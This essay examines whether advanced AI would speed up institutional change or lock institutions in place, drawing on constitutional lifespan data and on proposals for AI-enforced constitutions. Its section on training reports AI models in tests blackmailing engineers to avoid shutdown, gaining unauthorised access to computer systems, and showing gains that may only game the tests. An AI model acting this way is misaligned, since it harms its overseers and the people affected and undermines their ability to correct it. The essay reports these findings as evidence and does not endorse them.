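# Will advanced AI speed up institutional change or freeze it?

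## Two ways to read the historical record

An institution is a lasting set of formal or informal rules that shapes how people deal with one another, together with whatever upholds those rules. National constitutions, property law and the custom of queuing are all institutions. Institutions can last for centuries or collapse within a year. Persistence means how long an institution or its effects last.

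If AI systems take over much of the work of bargaining, governing and policing, the rules that people live under may become easier or harder to replace. The main evidence for guessing which is the past, and it can be read in two ways. According to the acceleration argument, AI makes institutions change faster, so history overstates how long future ones will last. The lower-bound argument is that enforcement by AI will make institutions last at least as long as they did in the past, so the historical figures are a minimum.

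### What upholds an institution and what ends it

Constitutions are a convenient place to start because their start and end dates are known. They also pose the problem of enforcement in its purest form, because nobody stands above a government to make it keep its own constitution, as a court can make two firms keep a contract. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) argue in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that a constitution works by coordination. A citizen or official who resists an overreaching president alone will probably lose, so each has reason to give in unless the others are likely to resist too. A written text helps because it defines a violation in advance, so everyone can expect the same act to provoke everyone else. A president who foresees that resistance stays within the limits. On this account, shared expectations uphold the constitution, and they are stronger where people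 know the document and regard it as legitimate.

Elkins and his co-authors trace most constitutional replacements to a chief executive who wants more power than the text allows, often during a war, a coup or another crisis that makes the old limits harder to obey. Such a leader can accept the limits, change them by the legal procedure, or discard the constitution. Latin American term limits provide an example of each. Mexico's 1917 constitution held its presidents to a single term. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, and in 1937 he declared it void and issued another.

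Outright replacement is only the most visible kind of institutional change. In *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2021) argue that social scientists have overemphasized stasis. They say most institutions change constantly, while earlier choices continue to influence the path they take and how they respond to shocks. The United States has kept one constitution since 1789 but has amended it, and the Supreme Court has reinterpreted it heavily. Venezuela, by contrast, had gone through 24 constitutions by 2007. A history of replacement may weaken the next constitution, since few people will take risks to defend one they expect to lose anyway. When Hugo Chávez could not get the amendments he wanted through a hostile legislature, he oversaw a new constitution in 1999 that lengthened his term.

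### How long constitutions last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that only half of constitutions last longer than 19 years, the median that people usually quote. Their 2007 draft, which covers 792 constitutions in independent states from 1789 to 2006, has a median of about 18 years and a mean of 17. A mean below the median is surprising when a few constitutions last for two centuries. It probably has to do with the 192 constitutions that were still in force when the count ended, whose final lifespans are unknown. This problem affects the median less, so the median is the better baseline.

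Constitutions' lifespans vary widely. About 7% last less than two years, and 19% reach fifty. The mean is 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The average has also fallen, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since. That trend remained after the three political scientists controlled for wealth, ethnic division, the age of the state and a list of crises, so the arrival of many poor new states does not explain all of it. The trend is weak support for the idea that faster change in the world shortens the life of institutions, because the study had no measure of how fast technology or society was changing.

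Flexible constitutions have tended to last longer, which is more troublesome for both arguments. In the 2007 estimates, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting to fifty, compared with 13% for one that is equally far below average. Norway's constitution, which turned 200 in 2014, is the standard example. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reported Ginsburg and Melton's conclusion that its best feature was how easily Norwegians could change it. Only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had reached a hundred years, though many of the 900 were too young to have had the chance. In the acceleration argument, easy renegotiation causes turnover, but in the past it has gone together with long life. And an enforcer that held everyone rigidly to the original text would remove one of the things that helped old constitutions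 last.

Part of the puzzle is that the nineteen-year figure measures how long constitutional documents last, while the arrangements of power beneath them can last much longer or end sooner. A country that amends its constitution every few years changes the rules but keeps the document. Chile kept Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution, with large amendments, through its return to democracy. Other countries replace the document without changing the type of government. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2007 under governments that Elkins and his co-authors class as authoritarian throughout. Much of the text also tends to survive replacement, since a new constitution correlates with its predecessor at 0.53 across 92 features.

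### The dispute over long-run effects

Economists have also looked for persistence by asking whether events from long ago still affect the places where they happened. One well-known study found that German towns that attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death were more anti-Semitic in the 1920s and 1930s. Other studies link the slave trade to present-day poverty in Africa, or colonial boundaries to poverty in Peru. If these results hold, institutions can shape behaviour for centuries after they disappear.

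Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, challenged the statistics in 2019. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* points out that neighbouring places resemble one another, so a hundred towns in one region may carry little more information than a handful of independent observations. A standard test that treats them as a hundred independent observations will greatly overstate the certainty of the result. In a second paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) demonstrated this with 250 imaginary towns and two unrelated maps of random noise. An uncorrected test found a "significant" link between the maps about 38% of the time, when it should have found one about 5% of the time.

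Defenders of the literature replied that Kelly had picked the simplest regression in each study, without the original researchers' controls for geography, and that the fuller versions held up well. Conley and Kelly's later work partly addresses this objection. They took a leading regression with its full set of controls from each of 30 studies, removed broad geographical trends and corrected for the similarity between neighbouring places. Two of the 30 remained significant at the 5% level. They note that an effect that fails the test may still be real, but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

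The study of German towns narrowly missed statistical significance in their table, with a p-value of 0.07. Voigtländer and Voth, who wrote the study, still stand by it. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* (2026), they answered a critic who had used language models to recode their historical sources. They report that the main results hold even with the critic's coding, including in comparisons of nearby towns. The two camps have moved closer on the general statistical problem. Müller and Watson, in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, showed that strong dependence between places can produce false findings even after the usual corrections. Voth has since helped write software to detect this dependence. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) present it, with a guide for other researchers, in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*.

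This weakens any argument that treats effects lasting for centuries as an established fact about institutions in general. It doesn't affect the figures for constitutional lifespans, which come from counting dated events.

### The two arguments

Several authors give reasons to expect advanced AI to speed up institutional change. Many rules survive because changing them would cost more than anyone stands to gain. If AI agents cut transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them and enforcing the agreement, people will renegotiate arrangements that they now put up with. Competition adds pressure, because when some firms and governments can quickly find and copy a better arrangement, others have a reason to follow. New technology can also make rules outdated. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs, and Elkins and colleagues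 expect a rigid constitution to do worse the faster its surroundings change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) stress the possibility of extreme stability in *AGI and Lock-in*, but they accept some of this argument. They point out that social processes and technical progress cause most wars and major shifts of power, and that both would speed up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. If wars and shifts of power sped up in proportion, people would see a lot of turmoil in a single year.

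The lower-bound argument starts from the reasons past governments fell. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and his co-authors, lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within, often with the help of the soldiers or police on whom the regime relied. AI systems need not age or change sides, so an institution that used them as its enforcers could survive crises that brought down its predecessors. However, foreign conquest stops mattering only if something like a world government exists, which AI does not bring about by itself. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. *AGI and Lock-in*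 also argues only that people could build institutions that last for millions of years, given enough investment and reliable methods for giving AI systems the intended goals. A true lower bound would also have to establish whether people will want to build them and manage to agree on it.

Persistence on that scale approaches lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event before which there is real uncertainty about how an important feature of the future will turn out in the long run, and after which a much smaller set of outcomes has any appreciable probability. They prefer this to the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), under which a locked-in feature is one that is almost impossible to change, because "impossible" depends on whose abilities one has in mind. Lock-in doesn't require an institution to persist, since human extinction also counts. An institution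 can also persist without being locked in, as when a constitution has lasted two hundred years but its third century is still wide open.

### A simple model of the disagreement

A simple model illustrates what the two sides would have to establish. Its starting point comes from the constitutional data, but the numbers for AI's effects are invented.

Let h be the breakdown rate, the chance per year that an institution ends or is replaced. If h is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(-ht) and the median life is ln 2 / h. A median of 19 years gives an h of about 3.65% a year. This model is crude, but it fits the record of constitutions fairly well. It predicts that 7% will end within two years and 16% will last fifty, compared with 7% and 19% in the 2007 estimates.

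Now suppose that AI multiplies the number of disruptive shocks by a, and that AI enforcement blocks a share b of them. A shock here is an event that would have ended the institution under the old kind of enforcement. The new breakdown rate is a(1 - b)h. Persistence rises only if a(1 - b) is less than 1, so b must exceed 1 - 1/a.

| Shocks multiplied by (a) | Share blocked (b) | Median life | Chance of reaching 50 years |
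|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19 years | 16% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 13 years | 6% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 63 years | 58% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 19 years | 16% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 190 years | 83% |

With three times as many shocks, institutions have shorter lives than before if enforcement stops half of the shocks, but their median life more than triples if it stops nine in ten. With ten times as many, enforcement has to stop more than 90% to lengthen institutions' lives at all. Near the top of the range, small differences in b have large effects. Raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the median life by ten, so the two sides can agree about most of the facts and still expect opposite futures. The more dramatic claims require nearly perfect enforcement. With a = 3, a median life of a million years would require enforcement to let through only about six shocks in a million.

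The model leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions favour one side. Shocks often arrive together, as when a lost war can bring a coup and a secession. If each crisis consists of three shocks and enforcement stops each one independently with a probability of 0.9, the institution survives the crisis with a probability of 0.9 cubed, or 73%. With three times as many crises, its median life is then about 23 years instead of 63. If a single flaw lets all three shocks through, median life falls less, but every institution that relies on the same enforcer shares the flaw.

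Breakdown rates also change with age. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins 2009), an extract from the book, reports that a constitution's risk of death rises to a peak at about age fifteen and then falls steadily until fifty. The fall may come partly from habit and growing legitimacy, and partly from the weakest constitutions dying early. Either way, assuming a constant rate makes old constitutions look more fragile than they are.

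The model also omits bypass, because it counts only endings. People bypass a rule by building an alternative outside its reach and leaving the rule itself unchanged. A bypassed institution has a breakdown rate of zero but very little effect.

The factors a and b are also not independent. The same AI systems that help a government detect a plot may help the plotters, which would push b down as a rises. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest an effect in the other direction. Rulers who face faster upheaval have more reason to seek stability, if only to stay safe during their own lifetimes, and they could add to it bit by bit. Such gradual gains matter because a constant breakdown rate, however low, eventually brings down every institution, whereas a rate that keeps falling need not. If h started at its historical level and halved every 19 years, the total risk over all future time would add up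 to exactly 1, and the chance of never breaking down would be e^(-1), about 37%. More turnover could even bring lock-in closer. If each new arrangement has some small chance of being able to make itself permanent, a world that goes through arrangements faster will reach one that can do so sooner.

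## A constitution enforced by AI

The most detailed case for the lower-bound argument is a plan for a constitution that AI systems would interpret and enforce. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worked out its parts in *AGI and Lock-in*. The philosopher William MacAskill condensed them into four steps in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He starts from a world where one power, which might be a country, company, alliance or world government, has become militarily dominant after the invention of AGI. Its leaders want their constitution to last indefinitely.

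### The four steps

The leaders begin by aligning an AGI to the constitution, which means building it to understand the document and to have the goal of enforcing it. The constitution can contain almost anything. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest rules that keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons, protect reverence for a religion, or require whatever a chosen group of people would have wanted. They expect an AI system to preserve such aims better than a written text can, because people can ask it about a case the drafters never considered and get a fairly definite answer.

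The AGI then needs the power to enforce the constitution. It could run the country directly, or the leaders could build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when a case is unclear. These robots would also stop anyone from building armed AI systems with other loyalties.

To guard against accidents, the leaders store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in several places. AI systems that work in the world have to keep learning, and learning may alter their goals. As a last step, the leaders therefore reload the stored original from time to time and use it to check whether its successors still follow the constitution.

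MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US constitution means. But the two men disagreed about what it meant. In 1791, two years after the constitution took effect, Madison argued in Congress that it gave the federal government no power to charter a national bank, and Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. A single official interpreter would avoid such disputes, but its reading could still differ from what many of the people who agreed to the constitution had in mind, and reloading the interpreter would bring back the same reading every time.

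### Redundancy and majority vote

Storing the constitution is the easy part. Suppose the leaders keep five copies in separate places, each copy has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and staff replace lost copies every January. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion, which adds up to about one in 10,000 over a million years. Error-correcting codes can also protect the text within each copy by adding extra digits that a computer uses to detect and repair corrupted digits.

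The calculation is only valid if the losses are independent. If an event that destroyed all five copies together also had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected life of the constitution would drop to about ten thousand years. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy every copy. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years is only 37%. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and machines running on nuclear power could keep running until the dust cleared. They are less sure about computer security, since a single hack might do worldwide damage in a world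 that had centralised its power.

An intact copy can still give a bad ruling. For important decisions, the plan is to load many copies of the original, brief each one differently, and follow the majority. The table shows the results if each copy, judging alone, makes a random error in 10% of cases. The last column adds a 2% chance that all the copies misread the case in the same way. Both rates are invented.

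| Copies voting | Wrong rulings, independent errors only | Wrong rulings, with a 2% shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Voting almost eliminates random errors but does nothing about shared ones. Copies of one network will share a lot of errors because they have the same weights. Varying the briefings helps if the error comes from how someone summarised the case, but not if the original training left a gap in the AGI's understanding of the constitution.

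### The four old causes of collapse

The plan addresses the four things listed in the previous section that brought down past governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. It relies on AI more for some than for others.

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed firearms during its isolation, and *AGI and Lock-in* attributes their return to the arrival of an American fleet in 1853. A power with no rivals would face neither problem, but AI does not by itself remove the rivals. MacAskill adds that several powers could each preserve their own order if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way. Past defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, were temporary. The plan therefore leaves open whether rivalry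 between the powers will continue.

AI could address ageing and death more directly. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would solve the succession problem, but perhaps not end the power struggles. Finnveden and his co-authors prefer newly designed AI systems to copies of a person, because some human goals are about oneself, and copies could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. The new systems would be designed without such goals, which means that immortality is useful to a regime only if alignment works.

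New technologies have often favored new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. A dominant power could ban the inventions it feared, but it would have to recognize them in time or stop all research. If it stopped research while it still had rivals, it would probably not stay dominant for long.

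AI would make the biggest difference in preventing rebellion. Every past ruler needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do all of those jobs, strikes and mutinies no longer threaten the state, leaving only active attacks, which constant surveillance could catch. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. Using that much to watch one person constantly would have cost roughly $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten years of progress would reduce that to between $300 and $15,000. MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not even need surveillance, because the regime could design a population that sincerely supports it. In either case, the AI workforce would hold the power that soldiers used to have, so the regime's safety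 would depend on that workforce's loyalty.

This depends heavily on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that nobody has solved it, but argue that the leaders would need to solve only a fairly easy version. Human-level AI would be enough, and its values wouldn't have to match its makers' exactly, as long as it stopped every serious violation and rarely interfered with ordinary life. The dominant power could also ban less carefully built AI, so its own AI wouldn't have to compete with it and there would be time for slow, expensive checks.

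The last of these concessions depends on the power already being dominant. While it is still rising, it has to use AI about as capable as its rivals' and can't be slow. Its leaders will have time to align AI carefully only after they have won with AI that was aligned in a hurry. If that hurried alignment fails badly, the three researchers expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, which would not be a return to the old pattern of human institutions rising and falling. So a failure of alignment would defeat this plan without supporting the acceleration argument.

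### Treaties that enforce themselves

Part of the plan could work without a single dominant power. The political scientist James Fearon lists commitment problems among three reasons why rational states may go to war. A commitment problem arises when a promise is hard to believe because the promiser could later gain by breaking it. Suppose country B will be twice as strong as country A in ten years. B promises never to use that strength to take A's territory, but A knows that B could change its mind, so A has a reason to attack now. Both would be better off with a binding agreement, but no court could bind them to one.

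MacAskill and *AGI and Lock-in* both suggest that AI could take the place of that court. Both countries would build their military and police systems with the treaty among their goals. If B's leaders later ordered an invasion, their own army would not carry it out. Such a treaty need not be permanent, and MacAskill expects that both sides would often want one simply to avoid war or economic conflict. This complicates the acceleration argument, because easier enforcement lowers transaction costs, which helps people strike new deals, but it also makes existing deals harder to escape.

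For this to work, each country must be able to verify that the other's systems are loyal to the treaty. Inspectors would have to find every armed AI system, including any that a government had hidden, and then understand the networks well enough to rule out a secret exception. Interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, cannot yet provide that understanding. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at the AI company Anthropic, whose team once aimed mainly for a full account of how networks work and now favours research that should help with safety within about 18 months.

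Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is less cautious. He believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis, he attributes much of the earlier pessimism to weak tools and the quirks of an old image-recognition network. He may be right, and that would help treaty inspectors greatly. But a government that wanted to hide an exception would try to put it among the neurons that nobody understood.

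### Possible and probable

*AGI and Lock-in* is about what people could build. Its authors call their arguments about storing values and resisting attack solid, but are somewhat less certain about alignment and keeping goals fixed. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could give up growth and technological progress to do so. Barring an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that even a trillion-year society is possible. But they acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution they could not change later.

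MacAskill's Forethought essay cites forecasts from the site Metaculus, which at the time put the chance of AGI arriving at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead of the rest, and he thinks it fairly likely that some people will use their new powers to try to control the long-run future. Overall, he estimates that the variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That estimate covers several causes besides AI-enforced institutions, including immortal rulers and the division of space among the first settlers, so it could be correct even if nobody ever sets up an AI-enforced constitution.

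As evidence that people will try to make their regimes permanent, MacAskill lists purges from the crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's Great Terror and Pol Pot's Cambodia. These purges are good evidence of motive, but they don't show that such attempts are likely to succeed. The Cathars did disappear, but Pol Pot's regime fell to a Vietnamese invasion within four years. A sceptic could reasonably reply that many regimes have tried to make themselves permanent and none has succeeded, so the outcome depends on how much AI changes the odds.

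Some people who take the idea seriously have found it hard to defend. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the series' two weakest points. He called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and linked to informal notes by Jess Riedel instead of a technical report. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later co-wrote, answers much of that complaint about feasibility but deliberately spends little time on how likely lock-in is.

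### Lock-in escape velocity

Leaders could pass the point where their rule can be reversed long before anyone has the technology for a permanent regime. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can make themselves very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to find ways of securing the next 20, then use the 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

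Whether the process can continue for ever depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the leaders have a 5% chance of losing power in the first period, and that this risk halves each period. Their chance of never losing power is 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, which comes to about 90%. If the risk stays at 5% in every period, that chance shrinks towards zero, and they are certain to lose power eventually. The table compares the two cases for periods that double in length, starting from ten years.

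| Periods completed | Years in power | Still in power if the risk halves each time | Still in power if the risk stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 70 | 91% | 86% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 90% | 70% |
| 14 | 163,830 | 90% | 49% |
| 17 | 1,310,710 | 90% | 42% |

The difference between 90% and zero matters less than it seems to. Leaders who never get the risk below 5% per period still have a 42% chance of lasting more than a million years, because the periods get so long. If every period lasted only ten years, they would have the same 42% chance of lasting 170 years. In practice, then, how long they last depends on the risk per year and on whether there is some part of it they cannot reduce. An undiscovered flaw with a one-in-100,000 chance of bringing down the regime each year would limit its median life to about 69,000 years, however much the leaders reduced the other risks.

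MacAskill suggests that America's founders may already have achieved something like this. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries, and could last far longer if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds them into AI-enforced institutions. However, this example is chosen with hindsight. Half of all national constitutions last no more than about 19 years, and nobody in 1789 had much reason to expect the American one to last so much longer.

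### Why faster change might lead to permanence

A supporter of the acceleration argument might accept all of this but reply that the leaders will never have their first quiet decade, because AI will cause too much change. There are two answers, and both assume that the acceleration happens.

As the previous section noted, upheaval gives rulers more reason to seek stability, if only for their own safety. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that rulers would also have more to spend on stability, since AGI could make societies extremely rich and people gain only so much from further consumption. MacAskill adds that longer lives would raise the reward for staying in power, and that surveillance would be easier to justify because it could also protect against real dangers, such as engineered diseases.

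In the previous section's breakdown-rate model, a hundredfold increase in disruptive shocks would cut the median life of a constitution from 19 years to about ten weeks. Leaders who wanted a 90% chance of keeping theirs for 40 years would need enforcement that let through only about seven shocks in 10,000. If they managed it and the pace of change later fell back to normal, the same enforcement would give their constitution a median life of some 26,000 years, far longer than they had set out to secure. They might not be able to build such a system, though, and the faster things move, the less time they would have to try. Leaders in several countries may also seek stability at one another's expense.

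The other answer is that the upheaval may end when a society reaches technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which it has made essentially every major discovery. After that, no new invention could cause further upheaval. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. On this view, centuries of constant change are no evidence that change will continue, and faster discovery brings its end closer.

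If 100 disruptive inventions remain and an institution has a 99% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all is 37%, whether they arrive once a decade over a thousand years or once a month over eight. In that case, acceleration brings the risk sooner but doesn't increase it. But monthly inventions would leave institutions very little time to adapt. If that lowered the chance of surviving each invention to 97%, the chance of surviving all 100 would be 5%. The roulette metaphor also assumes that society has stable states to settle into. New religions, ideologies and alliances don't require new technology, so people could keep creating them after technological invention ends.

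### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the idea in 2022, when MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* appeared. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that long life doesn't give an organisation stable values or control of the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are already "roughly immortal", but their values often change a great deal, as do those of individual people over their lifetimes. Software doesn't die either, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". Hanson argued that immortality doesn't guarantee control because it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. Bacteria compete fiercely, and biologists until recently thought they were immortal.

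Nations and firms replace their members all the time, so they are weak evidence about an organisation whose members are exact copies. Software is a better comparison. A stored program can stay the same for as long as someone maintains the copies, but it stops working properly when the hardware, the other programs it depends on, or its users' needs change. A constitution stored in an AGI could age in the same way. The system might give the same answers it would have given on the first day, even though the world has changed and those answers no longer make sense.

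*AGI and Lock-in*, published a year after Hanson's review, concedes much of this. It explains that error correction protects stored data and makes programs run correctly, but cannot prevent unexpected changes when a correctly running program processes new information. Human values seem to consist of many scattered habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's do too, learning about the world could shift them. Most goals also depend on other concepts, so a goal such as protecting democracy may change when the system's understanding of democracy does. Hanson doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning doesn't change, and the paper doesn't rely on one.

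The institution would use supervision to prevent drift in its AI systems. It would frequently reset them to a tested state. For jobs that require long experience, such as research, copies with less exposure to the subject would have to approve each new idea. They would also raise the alarm if a summary of the more experienced copy's reasoning showed it breaking a rule they treat as absolute. If an argument kept producing disagreement, the institution could bar its systems from considering it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy, technology and social change. This would probably prevent drift, but it would keep the systems stable by stopping the world around them from changing, which only a power without rivals could do.

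A less drastic design would protect the procedure for changing the rules but leave the rules themselves open to change. Finnveden et al. think it could be good for an institution to change only through a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. This fits the historical finding that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend. Both sides of the dispute would then be partly right, because the AI-enforced procedure might last for thousands of years while the laws made under it changed every month.

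Hanson also questions how anyone would become dominant. He thinks the only scenario MacAskill offers that looks remotely adequate is one in which a single AI quickly improves itself until it can outdo everyone else combined. He has long been sceptical of that scenario. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in by limiting competition between nations might itself cause lock-in. His point that rival alien civilisations would turn up in roughly a billion years matters less here, because an institution that lasted until then would already have far outlasted any in history.

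### How well training fixes values

Experiments now provide evidence about the first of the four steps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to correct a known fault in Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes misbehaved when acting on their own in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model might learn that engineers planned to shut it down and find material it could use to blackmail one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of a set of such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

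In the most efficient training, which looked quite different from the tests, a human user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. This matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on close imitations of the test could improve the score without making the model much safer elsewhere, which would make the remaining problems harder to detect. Anyone checking an AI enforcer before giving it an army would need to worry about this.

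Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. This lowered the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitutional documents survived a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports more discouraging results. The effects of documents about badly behaved AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and training on documents about good or bad AI made no substantial difference in more realistic tests. One possible explanation for the difference between the two groups' results is that the later training in Anthropic's experiment itself rewarded harmless behaviour,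 reinforcing what the documents had taught.

Models can end up with different values after the same alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different statements of intended behaviour, then gave both the same final alignment training, and the models generalised differently. This is encouraging for someone who wants an AGI to absorb a particular constitution, because such documents can shape what a model learns from later training. It also means that good examples don't determine which principles a model takes from them, so two models being considered as enforcers could do equally well in the same training and later disagree about a new case.

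Reloading a saved model restores its weights, but the model may behave differently in new surroundings. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. Models also answered differently when asked what they themselves believe than when asked what Claude believes. In December 2026, Lindsey still reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

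A 1% failure rate is a big improvement on 22%, but an enforcer that fails 1% of the time would almost certainly give in to at least one of a thousand serious temptations. Supervisors could catch many of these lapses if they failed independently, but copies of the same model may not. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so supervisors who read that reasoning will miss more. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames partly on poor operational security and partly on the models' willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task and their motivated reasoning, which would be a particularly bad trait in the sole interpreter of a constitution.

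AI may help to fix such faults. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved models' scores on ten kinds of alignment failure without making them less capable. This supports the view that enough time and investment will solve alignment, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones. An AI-enforced constitution would depend on those future models, and its founders would have to trust them with control of the army before seeing how they used it.

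## AI agents that bargain for people

Rulers who set up an AI-enforced constitution would protect an arrangement that suits them. Many other arrangements suit hardly anyone but last because changing them takes too much work. The acceleration argument assumes that AI agents would do that work.

### Why costly bargaining keeps old arrangements alive

The basic idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he recalled working out as a student that markets cost something to use. If these transaction costs exceed the gains from an exchange, the exchange doesn't happen.

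Coase's best-known example is an English court case of 1879. A London doctor built a consulting room at the end of his garden, next to the kitchen of a confectioner who had used a noisy mortar for more than sixty years. The doctor sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Suppose quiet was worth 100 to the doctor and the mortar was worth 60 to the confectioner. If bargaining were free, the noise would have ended whoever won the case. Had the confectioner won, the doctor could have paid him, say, 80 to stop, leaving both men 20 better off. Since the doctor won, the confectioner would have had to offer him at least 100 to accept the noise, which was more than the mortar was worth. The ruling would only have decided whether the doctor had to pay for quiet. Economists call this result the Coase theorem.

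Now suppose bargaining costs 50, for lawyers, noise measurements and evenings of argument. Ending the noise is worth 40 to the two men together, so a deal would leave them 10 worse off. If the confectioner has the right to make noise, he keeps pounding. If an AI agent cut the cost to 5, the two men would have 35 to share, and the noise would stop.

By the same reasoning, arrangements last longer when bargaining costs are higher. Suppose an arrangement is the best available when people adopt it, but the best alternative then improves by 2 a year. With bargaining costs of 50, nobody reopens the arrangement for 25 years. With costs of 5, they reopen it after two and a half years, which makes the breakdown rate h in the earlier model ten times as large. If conditions follow a random walk instead of drifting one way, the average wait would be one-hundredth as long, because the average time a random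 walk takes to get a given distance from its starting point grows with the square of that distance.

Coase regarded the theorem as a stepping stone to studying economies in which bargaining takes time and money. He argued that law matters a great deal in such economies because people trade rights to do certain things, and the legal system establishes who has those rights. Even stock exchanges, which textbooks treat as nearly perfect markets, have detailed rules about what members can trade and when. A deal about the mortar would end the noise but leave the law of nuisance unchanged. So easier bargaining can directly speed up changes to leases, wages and boundary fences, but it changes the rules behind them only if the people bargaining have the power to alter those rules.

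### Krier's proposal

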